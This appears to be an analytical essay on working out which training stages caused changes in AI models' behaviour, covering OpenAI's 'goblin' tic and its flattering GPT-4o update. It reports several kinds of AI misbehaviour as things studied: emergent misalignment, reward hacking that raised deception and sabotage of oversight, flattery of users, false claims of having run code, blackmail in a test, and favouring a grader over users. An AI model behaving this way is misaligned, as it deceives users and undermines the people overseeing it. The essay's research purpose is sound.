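These experiments show that fine-tuning on insecure code can make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Training on wrong advice about health, law or cars also produces broad misalignment, and so can reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues used it to train the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, the model became misaligned too. If a developer releases a new model that gives malicious answers to ordinary questions, those answers therefore do not identify the training data or the training stage that caused them.

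A calculation shows how much such experiments can contribute. Suppose a researcher considers three explanations for the June version's flattery equally likely, and assumes that exactly one is correct. The researcher tries each kind of training many times on open models and counts how often it produces a similar rise in flattery:

| Suspected cause | Probability before | Runs that produced the rise | Probability after |
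|---|---|---|---|
| New example responses | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| New preference training | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| New outcome-based training | 33% | 10% | 8% |

Each final probability is that row's share of the total (for example, 60/130 = 46%). The experiments make outcome-based training a much less likely cause, but they can't distinguish between the other two. A researcher who had tested only example responses would have had a real, repeatable result and could easily have mistaken it for proof that they were the cause.

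The amount and realism of the training matter too. Experiments often use only bad examples, which a developer would be unlikely to do by accident. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, broad misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. When they trained on writing by real people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not make a model broadly misaligned, although it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. If a kind of training changes behavior only in extreme amounts, it is a weak explanation for a similar change in a commercial release.

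Side effects can help separate the remaining candidates. Suppose the researcher fine-tunes the March version on compliments until it flatters in 35% of replies, as June does. If this copy also stops correcting users' factual errors, while June corrects them as often as March did, training on compliments is a poor explanation for June's flattery. If the copy matches June on many behaviors that the researcher did not train, the explanation becomes more plausible, though the copy would still need to match June better than a copy trained in some other way.

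### When a result carries over to a closed model

Researchers can't use an open model to find the source of a trait it lacks. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies a sentence pattern that chatbots overuse in Mandarin. Models available through APIs used the pattern between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times in human writing. Of 12 open checkpoints, from five model families before and after their training stages, ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. The open models' training did not reproduce the habit, so comparing their stages could not show what caused it.

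The same problem arises with a trait closely related to flattery. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, compared how often 106 models agreed with a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and with one that invites agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with the second wording, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Parikh then tested checkpoints from four open training pipelines, including OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, and found no clear sign of this resistance to leading questions at any stage. The newer closed models may have had a kind of training that these pipelines lack, but researchers can't identify it from the open checkpoints.

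Results can differ with model size even within one family. "Serendipity" became the favorite word of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model after SFT, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not produce it once in 50 attempts at any stage. A researcher who tested only the smaller model would have missed this change.

The starting model has to be similar in other ways as well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could partly predict how it would score on alignment questions afterward. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments, o3-mini became substantially more misaligned if it had not had safety training first. The team did not see this difference when it fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples. Outsiders rarely know how similar a closed model's starting point is to an open model's.

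A developer can check directly whether a finding from open models also holds for its own. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. They scored similarly to the production versions on tests of refusals, unsafe answers, alignment dilemmas and awareness of being tested. This agrees with the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values, and it is much better evidence about Gemini than any experiment on Llama. But Google DeepMind warns against extending the result to other developers' models and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

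The two kinds of Gemini model also cheated at similar rates on a coding task, which is surprising given the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward hacking. Both findings could be true if the example responses came from models that had already learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

Even a developer that knows which training stage produced a trait may struggle to identify the data responsible. Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait from the fine-tuning data often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. These traits included negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. An outsider who correctly traced June's flattery to supervised fine-tuning would therefore still not know which examples caused it, and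 they might not be the obvious ones, in which the reply flatters the user.

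## Developer explanations compared with outside inference

A developer can look up which rewards it used, which examples it trained on and how a model behaved halfway through training, while outsiders have to infer these. When the developer publishes some of this, its explanation can identify a training stage or even a single reward as the cause, which outsiders can't do by comparing finished versions. But they have to decide how much to trust the explanation.

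### What developers disclose

Release notes mostly describe behavior. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.5 Instant "more fun to talk to". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, reports that the model became better at meeting several requirements at once, better at understanding the goal behind a question, and more conversational. None of these improvements points to a particular training stage.

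System cards, the longer documents that accompany major models, concentrate on safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has a section on data and training, but it opens with what the model shares with OpenAI's other models, while a researcher comparing versions needs to know what differed. The card does name GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

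Postmortems, which developers write after something has gone wrong, can be much more informative. But they are rare, and they cover only problems that the developer noticed and chose to discuss. Some, like Anthropic's 2025 account of its infrastructure bugs, concern the serving layer. OpenAI has published two that deal with training, one about goblins and one about flattery.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured disclosure more systematically by scoring 13 developers on 100 one-point indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the team had also made several indicators stricter. One relevant indicator is whether the developer discloses all the stages of making the model, and another is whether it explains what each stage trains the model to do. Only about half of the companies disclosed this information,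 fewer than in earlier editions. Every company published a change log.

The published scores imply that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned either of those two points. Anthropic scored at most 3 out of 34 for the data, computing power and methods behind its model, all for data acquisition. OpenAI earned no points in that category that Anthropic didn't. OpenAI and Google also scored zero for information about the model itself, which includes the other models it was derived from. Outsiders who suspect that a new version learned a habit from an older one's answers therefore have little information from the developers to check this against.

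These scores are for models that were current in May 2025, such as o3, and don't cover later releases. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. OpenAI did submit one, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists licensed data sources as "Not disclosed".

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Those summaries could help answer questions about pretraining, but a list of data sources would not reveal a reward that favored particular words.

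### How to weigh an explanation

A specific explanation is more useful than a vague one because it can be shown to be wrong. A company's claim that it focused too much on short-term feedback would fit almost any flattering model, but anyone with access to a reward could check the claim that it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin".

The strength of a developer's explanation also depends on the evidence given for it. The best evidence would be a model retrained without the suspected cause, because a training stage's effect is defined by comparison with a model trained without that stage. Training records and comparisons of reward scores are weaker, because they show only that two things occurred together. If the developer gives no figures, readers have to take its word for the explanation.

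Companies also have an interest in describing a fault as small, hard to foresee and already fixed, rather than as the result of a choice they were warned about. An admission is therefore more believable when it makes the company look careless than when it makes the company look thorough.

Users can usually confirm a developer's claim that a behavior appeared and roughly when, but they can seldom confirm the cause. The developer can describe the behavior accurately and still be wrong about why it appeared.

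### OpenAI's account of the goblins

In April 2026, users found an odd line in OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. The line barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, trolls, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Kerns's *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (2026) mentions a Reddit post that drew attention to the line.

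OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) followed on April 29. The investigation it describes went roughly as follows:

1. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.
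2. After GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase. OpenAI found that it was concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".
3. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favor the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.
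4. OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training. They increased with the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion without it.
5. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. Most of the frogs were legitimate.

The second step implies a very large difference in the rate per response:

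Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

A response in the Nerdy style therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions on average as a response in any other style.

OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors while training the Nerdy personality, and that the habit of using them then spread. It also described a loop that could have strengthened the habit. The developer rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, and the model starts to use the tic more. The developer then uses the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more common.

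OpenAI's account is strong by industry standards because it identifies a particular reward and gives figures for several steps. The company had little obvious reason to invent the explanation, since the fault was mostly comic, though a story about solving a mystery and building new auditing tools is also good publicity.

The comparison of rewards is better evidence than the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, so it could have produced more goblins even if OpenAI had never trained the model on it. Comparing rewards for answers to the same task tests the reward directly and removes differences in subject.

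But OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. Both 16 out of 21 datasets and 160 out of 210 would round to 76.2%. If the words had no effect on the reward, at least 16 out of 21 datasets would still show an advantage about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also says this reward stood out from the others but doesn't give their results. Picking the most extreme of many rewards makes a chance finding more likely, though OpenAI already had grounds to suspect the personality training.

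The reward may not have favored creature words themselves, because answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so. If the scores had stayed the same, the reward would have been for playfulness, and the goblins would have been a side effect.

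A second reward that favored colorful metaphors everywhere could also explain why the rates with and without the prompt rose in parallel. Training the model again without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI mentions no such run in its account. It says the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

### What outsiders found, and what they could have found

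Users had noticed GPT-5.4's habit of mentioning goblins before OpenAI explained it. In March 2026, people discussed it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the title *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One commenter wondered what had caused the habit in post-training (the stages after pretraining) and pointed out that OpenAI had been promoting GPT-5.4's personality. Another suggested that "gremlins in the machine" is simply an efficient way to describe a system with hidden faults.

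Much of the evidence about GPT-5.5 came from people using it as an agent. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) describes users of OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, who found that the model kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". This made code seem a likely source of the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that OpenAI had trained the model heavily on coding problems and that engineers' talk of "cursed" behavior had developed into a wider verbal tic. If OpenAI's account is correct, the guess was right about reinforcement learning but wrong about what the reward was for.

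The post's author also tried to reproduce the habit through the API but couldn't in basic single-turn conversations, with either no system prompt or the one from Codex. One prompt asked for a creature whose name starts with G. These tests were poorly suited to finding the habit because OpenAI had described creatures appearing in metaphors, which don't fit in a very short answer, and the Codex prompt includes an instruction not to mention goblins.

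A better test would have asked pinned versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to explain the same software faults, office disputes and household problems. Each version would have answered with no system prompt, with the Nerdy prompt, and with a control prompt that asked for a playful style in different words. The researcher could have counted the creature words without a judge model. OpenAI published only extracts from the Nerdy prompt, but they include the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", so the researcher could have written an approximate version.

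If GPT-5 rarely mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt and GPT-5.4 often did, the prompt alone could not explain the difference, and new weights would be the likely cause. If the control prompt led to just as many mentions of goblins, the habit would be part of playful writing in general. If only the Nerdy prompt did so, training on that personality would be an obvious possible cause.

Readers can't make this distinction from the figures for ChatGPT as a whole. A 175% increase means 2.75 times as many mentions as before. OpenAI doesn't say what period the 66.7% covers, but if the same share applied just after GPT-5.1's launch, responses outside Nerdy would have contributed 2.75 × 33.3% = 0.92 times the old total. The whole increase could then have come from people using Nerdy, with no change in anyone else's answers.

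Detecting the spread to ordinary answers would have been much harder. Suppose GPT-5.4 mentions goblins in 10% of its answers under the Nerdy prompt and an earlier version does so in 3.3%. With 500 answers from each, a researcher would find about 50 and 17 that mention goblins, a clear difference. If the rates without the prompt are 78 times lower, the researcher could expect less than one such answer in 500 from either version. The researcher would need about 18,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

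| OpenAI's finding | What an outsider could have established |
|---|---|
| "Goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 | Whether API versions use the word more, but not its overall rate in ChatGPT |
| Nerdy produced two-thirds of mentions | How much the Nerdy prompt raises the rate, but not how many people chose it |
| The Nerdy reward favored creature words | Nothing direct, because OpenAI keeps the reward and the training answers private |
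| Mentions rose with and without the prompt during training | Whether both rates differ between finished versions |
| The fine-tuning data contained creature words | Nothing direct, because OpenAI keeps the data private |

An outsider could therefore have hypothesized, with reasonable support, that training on the Nerdy personality was responsible. Identifying a particular reward as the cause required OpenAI's records, because new example responses written in the Nerdy style would have produced much the same pattern in the API.

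Researchers can still run this test until OpenAI shuts down the dated GPT-5 snapshot, the natural starting point, in December 2026.

### Why GPT-5.5 pointed away from the cause

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did.

An outsider who had already guessed that Nerdy was responsible would have seen the fall in March as confirmation. But if the guess were right, it seems a model without Nerdy should have few goblins, and GPT-5.5 had more. A careful researcher might reasonably have dropped the idea and turned to coding practice, which seemed to fit what Codex and OpenClaw users were seeing.

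OpenAI removed an option from ChatGPT separately from the corresponding training, so the date of one can't be treated as the date of the other. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the cause, so its training could include the old reward, old examples or both, regardless of which options ChatGPT offered. Comparisons over time like those used for reward hacking depend on knowing when a developer changed its training, and here the public dates were misleading.

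As with reward hacking, a model can also pick up the habit from reused answers without receiving the original reward. Suppose an older model mentions goblins once in every 10,000 ordinary answers and 78 times in every 10,000 Nerdy ones. The developer collects examples for the next version, and 5% of them are Nerdy answers that have lost their system prompt. The rate in the examples is then:

(0.05 × 78) + (0.95 × 1) = 4.85 per 10,000

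A model that faithfully imitates these examples will mention goblins almost five times as often in ordinary conversation as its predecessor did. It would keep doing so after the reward was removed, as long as the old answers stayed in the data.

In such a case, the training stage responsible would differ between versions. Reinforcement learning would have started the habit in the older model, but supervised fine-tuning would have caused the increase in the new one, since fine-tuning on clean examples would have prevented it. An outsider who correctly attributed the habit in GPT-5.5 to supervised fine-tuning would seem to contradict one who correctly attributed it in GPT-5.1 to a reward.

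It is still unclear how much of this happened in GPT-5.5. OpenAI found "many" examples with creature words but doesn't say what share they made up or how many came from earlier models. It presents the loop as a way tics can spread, but doesn't measure how much each step contributed. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning included the Nerdy reward.

The fix won't show which of these possibilities is right. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models mention fewer goblins, either change could be responsible. Outsiders can still check whether the habit has faded, provided they test without an instruction that suppresses it. Codex includes such an instruction, and OpenAI published a command that removes it. Someone who compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in Codex without removing the instruction might have concluded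 that new training had ended the habit.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's two-part explanation of the 2025 flattery episode was vaguer than its later account of the goblins. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon reported extravagant praise from the model. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

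The system prompt was an early explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* directed readers to examples collected by Willison and by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, and to a change in the prompt that "may have caused this". This was plausible, and outsiders could have tested part of it by giving the old and new prompts to one pinned GPT-4o snapshot. If the new prompt had made that snapshot flatter people as much as the updated model did, the prompt change would have been enough to explain the behavior. If it had made little difference, a change in the weights would have seemed more likely, although the updated model might have responded to the prompt differently.

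OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two posts, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback". It said OpenAI had adjusted the model's default personality, but it did not identify a specific training change. Willison called the post "relatively thin". In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that the explanation avoided the main issue and asked when people would learn what changed in the model from day to day.

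In a more specific second post, on May 2, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought users' ratings had probably amplified the effect, because they can favor agreeable answers.

A small calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new rewards scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. Each new reward makes up 20% of the total when the developer adds it. The honest answer's overall lead is:

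With one new reward: (0.8 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.4) = +0.08

With both: (0.6 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.4) = −0.04

In this example, training with either new reward alone still favors honesty, but training with both favors flattery. OpenAI named only one new reward, so the second is hypothetical. The other changes OpenAI mentioned, such as fresher data, would have had to affect the model in some other way. OpenAI did not publish its rewards' weights or scores.

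The two posts also leave some doubt about whether the use of ratings was new. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI teaches its models, without saying that this was new. The second describes it as an additional reward in the April update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed OpenAI had not added such a reward before, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to choose training examples, but neither says so.

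OpenAI's explanation is more credible because the company admitted things that one trying only to protect its reputation would probably have left out. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its offline tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Its release process also had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's explanations also reveal a weakness in its tests. Its trials with small groups of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added as a training reward. If users' ratings favor flattery, a model trained on those ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them. The favorable trial results were therefore poor evidence that the new reward was safe.

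The causal claim has less support than the one about goblins. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and doesn't report how often the model flattered users before and after the update. It also doesn't report training a version of the update without the thumbs-up reward, or one that added only that reward. Lowe, a knowledgeable outsider, found the explanation plausible, but he was responding to OpenAI's statement and had no separate evidence.

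Outsiders can't easily supply that evidence, because there is no sign that OpenAI ever offered the faulty version as a pinned snapshot. Both posts discuss GPT-4o in ChatGPT and mention no dated API version. The GPT-4o snapshots from August and November 2024 are older than the update, so comparing them reveals nothing about it. The alias *chatgpt-4o-latest*, which Sanders named as an exception to OpenAI's promise not to change models silently, may have pointed to the faulty version for a few days. But answers saved from it in late April 2025 would not prove which weights produced them, and nobody could later send new prompts to the same model.

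In the second post, OpenAI also admitted that its release notes had contained too little information, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Users who read these notes will learn sooner that the model has changed, but OpenAI didn't promise to say which rewards or examples it changed. Its June 2026 announcement that GPT-5.5 Instant was more fun to talk to didn't mention training, yet it would have satisfied most of the promise.

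## What version comparisons cannot separate

OpenAI could connect the goblins to a reward because it had access to the reward. Outsiders have only the finished versions, and however well they measure a trait, many different accounts of training could explain why it changed from one version to the next.

Suppose a developer changed k training stages between two versions. Each stage could use its old or new recipe, so there are 2^k possible models. The developer has released only two, one with every old recipe and one with every new recipe. That leaves two of the four possible models missing if two stages changed, and 14 of 16 if four changed.

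### One rise, three explanations

In a hypothetical case, a developer changes both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) between two versions, but nothing else. The share of coding answers that falsely claim to have run code rises from 5% to 20%.

If the new SFT examples caused the rise alone, the four possible models would have these rates:

| | Old RL | New RL |
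|---|---|---|
| Old SFT | 5% | 5% |
| New SFT | 20% | 20% |

If the new reinforcement learning caused it alone:

| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old SFT | 5% | 20% |
| New SFT | 5% | 20% |

If neither change has any effect without the other:

| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old SFT | 5% | 5% |
| New SFT | 5% | 20% |

All three tables have 5% in the top left and 20% in the bottom right, the only two cells an outsider can measure. All three are believable. New examples or a new reward could each encourage false claims, as in the earlier test with coding requests. The two could also work together. The examples might teach the model to mention checks occasionally, and the reward might then strengthen the habit because answers that mention checks are often correct.

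Restoring the old examples would fix the problem in the first and third tables but do nothing in the second. These are only three of the possibilities, since the two missing cells could hold any other percentages.

### Why more testing doesn't help

More prompts reduce the sampling error on the 5% and the 20%, but even a million prompts would not fill the two empty cells. The new version has the same weights whichever explanation is true. The explanations differ only in what they imply about models that don't exist, which the researcher cannot prompt.

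Measuring other traits has the same limit, because each new trait adds two measured cells and two empty ones. A new trait helps only if the researcher has a reason to link it to a training stage, such as evidence that rewarding working code also makes models edit tests. That evidence has to come from somewhere other than the two versions.

A longer series of releases can make the effects of the two stages harder to separate. If a third version changes both stages again, each stage has three recipes, which makes nine possible models, and the researcher can test only three of them. With n such releases, the researcher can test n of the n² possible models.

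A version with only one stage changed is much more useful. Suppose the developer had also released a preview with the new SFT examples and the old reinforcement learning. If the preview made false claims in 5% of answers, the new examples could not alone have caused the rise, though they might still have been necessary. If it made them in 20%, the new examples were enough to cause it. Subtracting the preview's rate from the final version's gives the effect of the new reinforcement learning on a model trained on the new examples.

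Reliable information that a stage did not change is just as valuable. If the developer had kept the old SFT recipe, only one stage would have changed, and the two released versions would cover every cell of the table.

OpenAI published some information of this kind about pretraining in November 2026, when it released the log-perplexity of its base models, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. A researcher comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-6.2 should therefore count pretraining among the stages that probably changed.

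Similar scores are weaker evidence, because two separately pretrained models can predict text equally well. The tokenizer and the training data also affect the score. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on.

### Order and shares

Ciaperoni and colleagues describe a model's history as a sequence of checkpoints. Each intervention, such as a training stage, acts on the model that the previous one produced:

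M(t) = I(t) applied to M(t−1)

The result of training can depend on the order of the stages. Suppose a base model makes false claims in 5% of its answers. Supervised fine-tuning sets the rate to 10% whatever it was before, and reinforcement learning doubles whatever rate it starts from. The final rate is 20% if fine-tuning comes first and 10% if reinforcement learning does.

SFT, then reinforcement learning: 5% → 10% → 20%

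Reinforcement learning, then SFT: 5% → 10% → 10%

The same two stages lead to 20% in one order and 10% in the other. In real training, a stage's effect also depends on what came before it. In OLMo 3, reinforcement learning increased the use of "wait" far more when it started from the base model than when it followed other stages.

People often ask what share of a change came from each stage, but this may have no single answer. Suppose that someone could fill in the whole table for the two versions:

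| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old SFT | 5% | 10% |
| New SFT | 8% | 20% |

If we replace the SFT recipe first, SFT adds 3 points and reinforcement learning adds the other 12. If we replace the reinforcement learning recipe first, it adds 5 points and SFT adds 10. Both calculations are correct and both add up to 15. They disagree because 7 of the 15 points appear only when the two changes occur together:

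20 − 8 − 10 + 5 = 7

One solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each change's effect over every order of replacement. It gives SFT 6.5 points and reinforcement learning 8.5. These shares add up to the total, but they don't predict what would happen if the developer undid either change. Restoring the old SFT would lower the rate by 10 points, and restoring the old reinforcement learning would lower it by 12. It is therefore better to ask what undoing a particular change would do than to ask what share it contributed.

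The problem disappears when the stages don't interact. If the table had 17% instead of 10% in the top right, SFT would add 3 points and reinforcement learning would add 12, in either order. But a researcher needs the values in the missing cells to know that the stages don't interact.

### What prior knowledge adds

Researchers know something about what each training stage tends to do, and they might reasonably argue that this knowledge makes some tables more likely than others.

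All three explanations for the false claims fit the 5% and 20% rates equally well. By Bayes' rule, which we also used in the earlier calculation about June's flattery, those rates leave the relative probabilities of the explanations unchanged. A researcher who thought reinforcement learning was 60% likely to be the sole cause before seeing the rates should still think so afterward.

Further clues can change the probabilities. Suppose the false claims rose mainly on problems with checkable answers. The researcher judges that this pattern had an 80% chance of appearing if reinforcement learning acted alone, and a 40% chance under either of the other explanations. The table shows how two researchers with different starting views should respond:

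| Explanation | First researcher, before | After | Second researcher, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 60% | 75% | 20% | 33% |
| SFT alone | 20% | 12.5% | 60% | 50% |
| Neither without the other | 20% | 12.5% | 20% | 17% |

For the first researcher, the top row is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 out of a total of 0.64, which gives a probability of 0.75. Both researchers move toward reinforcement learning, but they still disagree about the most likely cause. To become more than 90% sure of reinforcement learning, the first would need three independent clues of this strength and the second would need six. Clues about a closed model are rarely independent, however. For example, a rise on math problems and a rise on programming puzzles may amount to only one clue.

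The starting probabilities matter so much that a researcher should publish them along with the conclusion. Evidence from other models can partly justify them. For example, the comparisons across developers make it reasonable to suspect reinforcement learning first when a model reward hacks. It is harder to choose a first suspect for sycophancy, since preference training raised it in fewer than half of the comparisons by Yang and colleagues.

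Investigators also can't use prior knowledge to give weight to a cause that nobody has thought of. Before OpenAI explained the goblins, at least one outsider suspected that training on coding problems had caused them. A list of likely causes drawn up then might not have included OpenAI's eventual explanation, a reward for a nerdy personality.

### What further access would settle

In an example from Ciaperoni and colleagues, a model recommends immediate medical help in 85% of urgent cases. The figure rises to 90% after fine-tuning on medical facts, then falls to 20% after a change to the model's prompt. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the prompt change counts as a behavioral shift. Without the intermediate checkpoint, an observer could not tell which intervention caused the drop.

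They call the search for the moment when a shift begins "onset localization". It is one of ten requirements they propose for explaining a change between checkpoints. Another is causal verifiability, which means that an explanation should make a prediction that someone can test by intervening on the behavior. Different kinds of access meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Access | What it would show | What it would leave open |
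|---|---|---|
| Both base models | Whether pretraining changed and whether the trait was already present | Which later stage changed the trait |
| Intermediate checkpoints of both versions | When the trait diverged | Whether a later stage would have had the same effect on the old model |
| Reward scores | Whether the reward favors the trait | Whether the reward changed the model's behavior |
| Training transcripts | Whether the trait appeared in training and earned rewards | Why it appears in situations unlike the training tasks |
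| Retraining with one old recipe | The effect of changing that stage | Which data or reward within the stage was responsible |

A researcher comparing two releases needs checkpoints from both, because the older version is usually not an intermediate stage in the newer one's training. Each version has its own sequence of checkpoints, and the two may share only a base model.

Suppose the older version made false claims in 4% of answers after SFT and 5% after reinforcement learning, while the newer one made them in 12% and then 20%. The 8-point gap after SFT is good evidence that reinforcement learning was not the only cause. The gap then grew by 7 points, but the checkpoints don't show whether the new reward caused this, because the old reward might have added just as much to a model that already made more false claims. Even if the two versions had made false claims equally often after SFT,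 the new SFT examples could still have been necessary for the later rise.

With access to reward scores, a researcher could test the narrower question of whether the new reward directly favors false claims of having run code. They could take 500 correct answers, add such a claim to a copy of each, and check whether the old and new rewards score the copies higher than the originals. If only the new reward did, it would be a strong candidate for the cause. If neither did, the new reward could still have made the false claims more common indirectly. GPT-4o, for example, became broadly malicious after training on insecure code, even though the training included no malicious answers to ordinary questions.

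Training transcripts contain the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. With the rewards attached, they would show whether false claims became more common during the run and whether those claims received higher rewards than honest answers to the same problem. OpenAI did something similar with its goblins, and the same doubt about the cause would remain.

Retraining is the only item in the table that produces a missing model. The developer would restore the old recipe for one stage and keep the new recipes for the others.

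The number of runs grows quickly as more stages change. If four stages changed, undoing each one separately takes four runs, but testing every mix of old and new stages takes 14. Saved checkpoints reduce the computation, since a developer that wants to undo only the last stage can restart just before it. The developer should also rerun the new recipe, changing only the random seed. If the new seed alone moves the rate of false claims by 4 points, a 3-point difference after restoring an old stage is weak evidence that the stage had an effect. Ciaperoni and colleagues' placebo controls serve the same purpose.

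### What access embedded evaluators have

Until recently, outside evaluators saw little of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's reasoning. OpenAI reviewed and approved what the evaluators published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and so could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development.

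In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said this would let the evaluators observe training and examine how models are built. Such access could cover most of the items in the table. The companies have since agreed to narrower access, particularly at OpenAI.

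Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions similar categories only as reasons to redact what METR publishes. Neither article mentions rewards, checkpoints or retraining. METR may be able to see training records, but the public descriptions don't specify which ones.

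OpenAI has been more specific, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Apollo's access comes closest to what is needed to answer a question about training stages. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it includes relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs with available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.

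Apollo Research will use this access to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites its earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Tracking models through training in this way could also show when false claims or flattery began to rise, but neither is among the pilot's four stated subjects.

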